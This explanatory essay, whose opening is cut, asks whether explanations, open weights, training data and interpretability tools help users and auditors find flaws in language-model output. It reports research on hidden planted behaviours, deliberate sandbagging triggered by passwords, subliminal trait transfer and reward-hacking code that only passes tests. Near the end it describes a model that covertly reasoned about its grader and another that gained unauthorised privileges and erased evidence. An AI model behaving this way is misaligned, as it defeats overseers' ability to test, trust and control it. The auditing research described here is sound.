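| ChatGPT-5's arguments | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Arguments by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's arguments followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were 72.5% accurate, and were the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%.

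This result conflicts with the tally. Fok and Weld include an earlier study of logical reasoning, from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert arguments, and classify its explanations as not letting people check the answer. The outcome may have differed because the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, not only the one it chose. A student could then compare the comments and notice that a rejected option was stronger. In the experiment with the fictional chatbot, people saw an argument for only one side. If this comparison explains the different outcome, the LSAT result supports Fok and Weld's theory even though it contradicts one of their classifications. Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

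There are good reasons to replicate the study. The groups were small, so the improvement in catching errors amounts to a rise from 22 to 38 corrections out of 80. No group worked without the model, so we don't know whether students with the model did better than students alone would have. The paper also reports an identical test result for overall accuracy and for error correction, which would be a surprising coincidence and may be a reporting mistake.

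Explanations were less useful in the same researchers' experiments with visual puzzles. In one, 100 students were right 24.6% of the time without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the model's answer. Adding written arguments or heatmaps of the image regions that had influenced the model did not significantly improve their accuracy. In another, 27 students saw the model's answer and then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

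A logic question contains everything a student needs to judge an argument about it. The shop owner cannot judge an argument about code, so she is less likely to benefit. Even in the most successful LSAT group, students left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments showed laypeople a language model's weights or activations, and studies that do are hard to find. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) studied a related idea by showing people ten responses to a request instead of one. This lets people see how much a model's answers vary, but they still see only its outputs.

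A direct test could recruit shop owners who cannot read code and give each of them several payment pages written by a language model. Security specialists would identify beforehand which pages leak data. For each page, the shop owners would decide whether to publish it or spend part of a limited budget on an expert review, the same decision real shop owners face.

The researchers would assign participants at random to one of six groups:

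1. The page alone.
2. The page with the model's argument that it is safe.
3. The page with a readable display of the model's internals, for example the labelled features that were active while it wrote the page.
4. The same kind of display, but secretly taken from a different page.
5. A one-line warning whenever the readings of the internals suggest a leak.
6. The result of an independent security test, with a file address that the shop owner can open herself if the test finds a leak.

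If the genuine display worked no better than the mismatched one, people would be responding to the presence of technical information rather than its content. Comparing the genuine display with the one-line warning would show whether users need to see the model's internals or only need someone to interpret them. The independent test would show how much more protection users get from checking the page directly.

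The researchers would need to count the safe pages that people send for review as well as the leaking pages that they publish. Otherwise, a display that made people distrust everything would look like a success. If each person judged one leaking page, the study would need roughly 300 people per group to detect a fall in published leaks from 78% to 68%, which is about the effect of sources in the chatbot experiment. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The study would need about 1,800 people in total, well below the 3,800 in the apartment experiments.

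There would be a good case for showing internals to ordinary users if this led to fewer published leaks than both the mismatched display and the short warning, without many more unnecessary reviews. But the apartment experiments suggest that the warning would do better.

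## What experts can and cannot learn from published weights and training data

The shop owner could leave the inspection to a security specialist. Suppose the model that wrote her payment page is fully open, meaning the developer has published its weights, training data and training code. The specialist downloads all of it to find out whether the model tends to write pages that leak card numbers, and whether anyone at the company made it do so on purpose. With ordinary software, he would have a fair chance of answering both questions.

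### Why software is easier to inspect

Specialists can read a program's source code and check that the program on their computers came from it. In a "reproducible build", they compile the code under controlled conditions and compare the result, bit by bit, with the program the company distributes. If the company has added anything that isn't in the source code, the two files differ.

A language model's weights are unreadable, and repeating its training is expensive. Zingg and colleagues add that a specialist who repeated the training with the same data and code would almost certainly get different weights, so a mismatch would prove nothing.

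Publishing a program's source code does not guarantee that people will find its flaws. Zingg and colleagues cite a comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed programs in the number or severity of their vulnerabilities, and cases in which flaws in open code went unnoticed for years. The evidence that public scrutiny catches more flaws is therefore mixed even for software, and models are harder to inspect than programs.

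Some of what a model developer publishes is ordinary software, though, and the usual ways of checking software work on it. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face with malicious loading scripts, which a reviewer can read and report. The specialist can also compute a hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer published. That protects him from a doctored copy. Because he runs the file himself, he also knows he is using the same model he tested, whereas a company that hosts a closed model could switch models without telling him.

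### Did these weights come from this data?

Training gives different results each time partly because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. Training consists largely of such sums, and every step builds on the rounded result of the one before.

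A dishonest developer could publish a harmless dataset alongside weights that it trained on different data. Zingg and colleagues warn that even a government auditor with access to everything might examine data and code that the developer never used. Official approval would then lead people to trust the model more than the audit justified.

The company Gensyn has shown that a developer can remove the uncertainty. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.61 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens with software that always adds numbers in the same order. An auditor can rerun any of the 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and should get exactly the published result, down to the last bit. But the training ran about five times slower than a well-optimised version would have. Partly for that reason, Gensyn used a tenth as much training data as a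 comparable open model had, and its model scores lower on standard tests.

No single auditor can check the whole training run. It took 48 processors 27.8 days, so one processor would need roughly 3.7 years to repeat it. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check a few steps each. How well this works depends on how many steps the developer altered. If the developer departed from the published recipe in 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. If it altered only one step, 1,000 random checks would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it, so the volunteers would have to check nearly the whole run to be confident of catching it.

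*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer does most of the work of verifying training. The software records a compact fingerprint of the weights and the data at each training step, links each record to the previous one, and reruns a random selection of steps. Someone else can check the chain of records with little computation and without seeing how the developer trained the model. On a model with about two billion weights, the system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. Among earlier methods, cryptographic proofs are usually too slow for large models, and statistical tests can confirm that a model learned from the declared data but often miss undeclared additions. A weakness of the practical version of Liu and Sharma's system is that it assumes the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines.

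In "attested training", the developer runs the training inside a sealed part of a processor. The hardware signs a report of which code ran, and the code records which data went in and which weights came out. Anyone with the published files can compare them with the report. They then have to trust the chip manufacturer and the seal instead of the developer. So far, attested training has been practical only for small models and for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that most of the sealed areas now in use are on general-purpose processors, while large models need the speed of graphics processors. *PAL\*M* (2026) presents a framework that covers both kinds of processor.

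All these methods address one source of the shop owner's leak, a hidden behaviour that the developer created by departing from the published recipe. They don't help if the leak comes from the published data itself. An auditor who has verified the training would still have to work out from the data what the model learned, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they say that the auditor can be certain which biases may be present.

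### Reading 15 trillion tokens

Suppose the training data contains 15 trillion tokens, at about 0.75 words per token. A person who read 250 words a minute without ever stopping would need

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes,

or about 86,000 years. The data for OLMo-2-32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is smaller, at 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Reading it would still take about 26,000 years.

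A program can easily find an exact phrase, or a file that matches a known fingerprint, as in the search of LAION-5B. Insecure code is harder to find. The specialist could search for programs that write card numbers to a text file, but he would also find pages that show such code as a warning, and he would miss tutorials that make the same mistake in different words.

Small error rates also matter at this scale. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 of OLMo's documents would produce 3.2 million false alarms. Checking them at a minute each would take one person about 27 years of full-time work. The specialist could have another language model check them, but he would then need to know whether that model recognises insecure code, which again means judging a model's answers.

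Training data is more useful for explaining a systematic flaw than for discovering it. Testing a sample of the model's payment pages for the leak takes less work than searching the data. If many of the pages leak, the data may help him find out why, and perhaps which other faults came from the same tutorials.

Data may also be missing or altered. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the text, and whoever controls those pages can change them after training. Others publish most of the data but leave out parts they have no right to share.

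Deliberate faults are the hardest to find. According to Zingg and colleagues, a few documents among billions can introduce a fault that inspection of the data and weights misses, and so can a developer who wants to conceal something. They add that even if someone finds the fault, it may be impossible to prove who put it there.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Even an expert who read all of a model's training data without error could miss a trait the model learned from it, because the data may contain no visible sign of that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026).

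1. The researchers tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any reply that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of these replies.
4. They train a control student on numbers from a copy that was never told to love anything.
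5. They ask both students to name their favourite animal.

In many cases, the student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control does. Van der Weijden and colleagues also tested politicians, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while a student trained only on numbers from a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. Training on numbers from teachers that favoured a politician also made Qwen students more likely to name any favourite politician. The control students refused to name one about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

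That was an extreme case. Some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, hardly responded to any of the traits.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that in some smaller models, part of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. In Pythia, a family of fully open models, 40 to 92% of the effect survived, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo models. The data can therefore contain a statistical trace, but an inspector who noticed that some numbers were slightly too common would have no reason to connect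 them with the teacher's favorite animal.

### How much depends on a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models, and they proposed a theory to explain this. If a developer changes a model's weights to give it a trait, the change also slightly affects the numbers the model writes. A student that starts from the same original weights and learns to imitate those numbers will, under certain conditions, shift its own weights in the same direction and acquire the trait too. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers need not have that effect.

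Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the two models had in common. They trained thousands of students with different settings and counted those whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. The table shows the results for small Pythia models and, in the last row, for pairs of a Pythia and an OLMo model. Rises are in percentage points, and the median covers only the students that exceeded every control.

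| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

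The effect therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but without one it is usually absent or tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that two variants of one OLMo model could pick up each other's signals, but models from different families could not. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill, counting the letters in words. Students that shared a base model with a skilled teacher reached up to 59.8% accuracy after training on its answers, compared with 26.6% for a control student. A student with a different base model reached 9.5%, practically the same as its control, although it could learn the skill when trained on it directly.

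Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect matters much in practice. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A Qwen student trained with the model's standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given that instruction and 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%.

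Tang and colleagues contradict part of this, since they produced the effect while training all the weights of a Pythia model. That model has 160 million weights and Qwen has about seven billion, so each result may be right for its own model. The dependence on context isn't reassuring either, because a tester who left out the standard instruction would have seen little sign of the wolf.

Subliminal learning matters for open data because developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Zingg and colleagues cite Nemotron, from the chip company NVIDIA, and Apertus, a Swiss model, as examples, and both count as fully open. If the model that wrote the text is closed, outsiders cannot inspect it for traits it might pass on. The evidence on base models suggests that this risk is small when the two models are unrelated. The risk is greatest when a company trains a new version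 of a model on the output of an earlier version with the same base. In that case, the company could check the earlier version for faults before using it. However, the models in these experiments passed on preferences and a skill, and no experiment tested a habit like saving card numbers in the wrong place.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

Open training data can also help an inspector who starts from a single answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's answer copied word for word in the model's training data. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens.

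OLMoTrace is fast because the Allen Institute has sorted the data in advance. The index has an entry for the passage that starts at each position in the text, and the entries are in alphabetical order. To find a phrase, a program compares it with the middle entry, rules out the half of the index where the phrase cannot be, and repeats the process on the other half. Searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. OLMoTrace finds the longest match starting at each point in the answer, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, and shows up to ten documents for each.

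In one example, the model stated that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. A user could click on the sentence to open a web page from the training data that contained it. In another, a step in the model's solution to a competition problem also appeared in the training data. Such matches can show that a model may be repeating something rather than working it out.

Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not show that the document caused the answer, or that the answer is true. The web page may be wrong, and the model may have learned the fact from many other pages. Methods that estimate which documents influenced an answer need too much computing power to use on trillions of tokens. Many of the matches are only loosely relevant. The first document shown scored an average of 1.82 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, as rated by another language model.

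Code is difficult for OLMoTrace to trace. A model that adapts a tutorial to the shop owner's page will probably change names, such as "customer" to "buyer", and each new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with changed names. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but it often failed to rank the true source first for passages longer than 15. A line of code that saves a card number could easily exceed 15 tokens.

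When OLMoTrace finds the tutorial, it helps with a systematic flaw, because the specialist can look for other copies and the developer can remove them before training the next model. It is less useful for a single mistake, where the model may have combined harmless pieces of training data in a harmful way. It can help with a hidden behaviour only after the model has given an answer that shows the behaviour.

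### Checking whether a model has seen the test

Developers advertise their models with scores on public tests. If the test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone can search open training data for the questions, but outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model has seen them. This matters to the shop owner because a model that had memorised a test of secure programming would look safer than it is. A score on questions the model has not seen gives a better estimate of how often it makes single mistakes, although the score doesn't show whether her page contains one.

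A simple search misses reworded test questions for the same reason that OLMoTrace misses renamed code. Publishing all the data may also be unnecessary for this purpose, because Liu and Sharma's records let an outsider ask whether a particular test question was used to train an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps the data private.

### From a finding to a safer model

Research on subliminal learning shows what open models make possible. The original team ran its main experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 through a fine-tuning service that no longer exists, so van der Weijden and colleagues used open-weight models instead. The developers of Pythia had also published versions from different stages of training, which allowed Tang and colleagues to find that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop at different times. Zingg and colleagues add that much of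 what is known about the security of language models came from research on open models and also applies to closed ones. The shop owner may therefore benefit from research on open models while using a closed one. Such research can reveal systematic flaws and show how hidden behaviours arise, including some that nobody has yet seen in a commercial product.

Fixing a fault in a model is harder than finding it. A programmer can often fix a security hole in ordinary software by changing a few lines, but Zingg and colleagues report that cheaper fixes for models, such as further training, are unreliable and sometimes only make the fault harder to detect. They consider retraining from scratch the only sure remedy, and it is too expensive to repeat for every discovery. Even without repairing the model, the company that hosts it for the shop owner could scan the code it writes for the leak before showing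 it to her.

Zingg and colleagues think a closed model may currently be the better choice for users with little technical expertise. Such users gain little from an open release, while attackers can study the weights to find ways around a model's safeguards. This is reasonable advice for the shop owner choosing a model, but it doesn't mean that every developer should keep its models closed, because that would make the research that protects her much harder.

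Zingg and colleagues name two advances that would make open data much more valuable: a scanner that reliably finds planted faults in it, and attested training that works for the largest models. The scanner would catch some hidden behaviours before training starts, and attestation would assure the specialist that he was examining the right data. Neither would guarantee a safe payment page, since a model trained honestly on harmless text can still produce harmful output.

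A third advance would be to read what a model has learned directly from its weights, without knowing which data to suspect. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, report early success with a method they call "weight lens". They trained student models on number sequences from teacher models with a preference, such as for a particular animal, and the method identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. It worked even for traits that did not show up in the pictures an image generator made with the student's help. But the researchers had planted these traits themselves. An inspector looking for the shop owner's leak would need a method that also finds faults nobody planted, in a model that has learned many other things.

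## Do readings of internals find what tests of behaviour miss?

Researchers usually test auditing tools on models they have trained to misbehave in secret. Because they know what they planted, they can score how well an auditor finds it. In these tests, reading a model's internals has sometimes revealed things the model did not disclose in conversation. The tools have done worse at explaining behaviour that nobody planted. This matters to the shop owner because her leak may well come from old tutorials rather than from a saboteur.

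### How activations become words

A probe, strictly speaking, produces a number. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is an activation, and researchers fit each *w* to labelled examples. For a deception probe, they can record a model's activations while it plays an honest character and then a dishonest one, and choose the *w*s that give the dishonest recordings higher scores. A probe scores activations only for the property researchers trained it on.

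An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator selects part of a conversation and asks in plain English what the activations there represent, but she still has to think of the right question.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that needs neither labels nor questions. It consists of two language models. One turns a list of activations *x* into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt list *x̂* close to the original, as measured by the average of (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)².

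Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents its method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but the training does not guarantee that the text is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the reward does not penalise false additions. For example, if a description reads "a payment page for a bakery in Leeds" and the model that reconstructs the activations from it ignores "Leeds", including that word does not lower the reward, whether or not the bakery is there.

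Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, add that a description could also score well by repeating the text the model had just read. With longer training, the reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became less useful for two of the tasks they tested. They reduced false claims by having another language model reward true statements briefly at the end of training, but doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

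### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Others, when they cannot solve a programming problem, write code that only returns the results the tests expect and present it as a complete solution.

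Each behaviour comes in four versions. The researchers planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

The investigator was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

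| What the investigator had besides chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Giving the target the start of a document to continue, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
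| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adding a pattern meant to make the target more honest to its activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only black-box access. The five white-box tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, a method that decodes half-finished predictions, and two kinds of steering, which adds a pattern to the activations to change what a model writes. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. When the target had the weaker training against confession, they raised average success from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but changed it by less than one percentage point on models that had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the investigator's average success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

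The five tools varied widely around their average of 46.9%. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat alone on those models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best.

Even so, the best black-box tool reached 86.6% on the same models, partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. The models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the tool works by asking a model to continue a document. A security specialist could not expect the same result with the shop owner's model, because nobody would have trained it on thousands of documents saying that it will leak card numbers.

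AuditBench also has no harmless models. An investigator loses nothing by suspecting everything, so the success rates don't show how many false alarms a tool would cause.

### Why good evidence often failed to help

Some tools produced accurate clues that the investigator did not turn into a correct answer. Often it did not use the tools. When it had the document-continuing tool without the helper, it never tried the tool in two-thirds of its investigations. When it could write the start of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

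Other tools distracted the investigator. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The Petri transcripts had a mixed effect. With them, the investigator found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it recognised a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. A tool that is worse on average may still reveal different faults, so an auditor with enough time should run both kinds of investigation separately.

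The investigator also struggled to form the right hypothesis. On the model that cheats on programming problems, sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is closely related to the cheating, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. To expose the cheating, it would have had to give the model an impossible problem and check how its solution worked. A security specialist who saw a feature for "writing to a file" on the shop owner's page would need to make a similar inference.

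Readings of internals helped uncover one behaviour but not another. The first was scepticism towards laws on AI. On one class of model, chat alone uncovered it in 1 of 16 attempts, sparse autoencoders in 8 and activation oracles in 14, while two of the black-box tools uncovered it in 15. The second was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped, probably because they read activations from 50 general questions, which would not trigger the behaviour. A black-box tool worked because the target model, when asked to write the user's next message, invented users who said they came from Anthropic.

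Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable investigators may make better use of what they find. But an experiment with skilled people suggests that greater capability alone would not solve the problem.

### The underperforming model that experts called safe

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how tightly to guard a model. A model that underperforms on these tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would look safer than it is. Detecting sandbagging is a natural use for white-box tools, because sandbagging defeats tests of behaviour.

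The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a game on this problem with partners at Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and a blue team had 160 person-hours to find out which were sandbagging. The two sandbagging models had learned to imitate a much smaller model's answers, so that their mistakes looked genuine. They performed at full strength only when the prompt contained a kind of password. For the model called Oak, the password was the number of spaces used to indent a description of its tools.

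The red team gave some of the models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team. One harmless model, Yew, was a copy of the blue team's small trusted reference model, with added layers that did nothing. The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after the rules allowed the team to train the models.

| Model | What it was | Before | After |
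|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless copy of the reference model | 95% | 95% |

At first the team classified only Oak correctly, while tossing a coin for each model would get two or three right on average. The team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It probably exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

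The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It also had deception probes, and their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks. The probes had correctly picked up something the behavioural methods missed, but the team did not act on it.

The team had reasons to doubt the probes, which were also set off by double negatives and by repeating the options in a multiple-choice question. Oak's probe was useless because its scores did not rise even when the team told the model to underperform. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when the team later used a larger set. Even Cedar's results were puzzling, since in noughts and crosses the probes tended to indicate more deception when the model played well than when it blundered. Taylor and colleagues think that checking which words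 set off the probes would have given the team more confidence, though not indisputable evidence.

Training worked better. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much its test score rose. Cedar's score rose sharply on many tasks, which changed the team's mind about it. Training would probably have exposed Oak too, but the team ran out of time to train it on the hacking tasks. The same training also raised Baobab's score on one test by ten points, so the team continued, wrongly, to suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

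An auditor needs a model's weights to train it, but does not need to interpret its activations. So access to the weights can help even if interpretability does not.

The study covered only two games, ten models and one blue team, too few to give reliable detection rates. Its rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat white-box detectors. Earlier work has shown that such training is possible, and a malicious developer would not be bound by the rules.

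### The 53-point gap in a clinical study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined errors that nobody had planted. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged dangerous. The model's answers flagged 65 of the dangerous cases (45.1%). A probe trained on the doctors' judgments separated dangerous from harmless cases with a score of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behaviour.

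The difference between the two figures is not meaningful because they measure different things. The probe's score, AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen dangerous case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The model's 45.1% is the share of dangerous cases that it flagged. A model that flagged every patient would score 100% on that measure but have an AUROC of 50%.

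The 45.1% is also too low, because the program that searched the model's answers for key phrases missed some warnings, such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. With a better program the figure rises to 72.9%, and the same subtraction gives 25 points.

There may be a further problem with the probe. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that could only tell these two sources apart would already reach an AUROC of

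0.917 × 0.734 + ½ × (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.83.

The first product is the chance that a random pair consists of a dangerous case written by the doctor and a harmless real message, which such a probe would rank correctly. The bracket covers pairs from the same source, where the probe would do no better than chance. The actual probe scored above 0.83, so it presumably detected some of the danger as well. But part of its score may reflect differences in writing style rather than medical knowledge. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

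The attempts to correct the model are more informative than the gap. Basu and colleagues found 3,695 sparse-autoencoder features associated with dangerous cases. Setting the 20 most relevant to levels typical of cases the model had caught changed no answers. Their best method added a pattern that distinguishes the dangerous cases the model caught from those it missed. At high strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct warnings into misses, leaving 64 dangerous cases undetected.

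Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a model may not translate into action. They cite the 53-point gap, which their abstract describes as a gap between internal representations and "output correction", but the number does not measure correction. The failed repairs support their argument better, at least for one small model.

A hospital could benefit from the probe without repairing the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using it as a separate alarm that sends suspicious cases to a person. This is a sensible use, and the patient would not need to understand the probe. However, the researchers needed doctors' judgments to train it, and such labels would not exist for a question that no expert can answer.

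### Can readings explain an ordinary mistake?

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of these tools on behaviour that researchers had not planted. One of its examples is a short function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. It picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, max, and then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) picks a number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, which gives a number from 2 to 11. Google's open model Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9.

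The parameter names may have misled Gemma, because "max" sounds like an upper limit. When the researchers renamed max and min to a and b and left the rest of the program alone, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict which changes to the prompt would change that behaviour, so explanations can be scored without knowing everything that happens inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues used an AI investigator to find thousands of odd responses, mostly to prompts from real users, and to test possible causes by editing the prompts. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was no more than 15 points.

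Another AI model then predicted whether a given edit would work. It received the conversation and a description of the edit, and in some conditions could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 predictions.

| Predicting model | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
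| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers also had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and his three co-authors had helped create natural-language autoencoders, so the researchers did not want the tools to fail.

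The readings usually included both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Among 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour, the link appeared in three of the natural-language autoencoder's readings. These readings also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

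A plausible reading can still mislead. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch but did not name a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The readings mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that the default did not matter. Without the readings, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

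### What the test leaves out

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predicting model to read activations but not to change anything. If it could edit the prompt, it could run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to doing the same. The restriction was necessary for a fair test, but it removes one of the main advantages of white-box access. The counterfactual test therefore does not evaluate methods that intervene on a model's internals, such as switching features off, which is how researchers corrected the profession classifier.

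It also covers only mistakes whose cause someone can isolate by editing the prompt. Nobody needs an activation reading for those, since the edit gives a better answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but argue that if a tool fails when its answers can be checked, it deserves less trust when they can't. That seems right to me, although some of the failures might be specific to questions about cause and effect.

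Bazzani and Mossing's results fit that possibility. They showed Qwen3-8B a series of questions in which a black square marked the correct option, and then one in which the square marked a wrong option. When the model answered incorrectly, they used a reading of its internals to judge whether the square had caused the error. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the tool made these judgments noticeably better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

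The readings did better with facts. Qwen usually identified the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. So the tool brought out information that the model had but did not report well. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone. An overseer may therefore gain little from reading a model's internals if a stronger model is available, which is not possible when overseeing the strongest model of the day.

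### What developers report from real audits

Anthropic uses these tools before it releases models. Bazzani and Mossing describe two cases. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found readings in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the output did not acknowledge this reasoning. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain privileges it was not supposed to have, then removed the evidence. According to the readings, the model was trying not to get caught and had deliberately made parts of its exploit look harmless.

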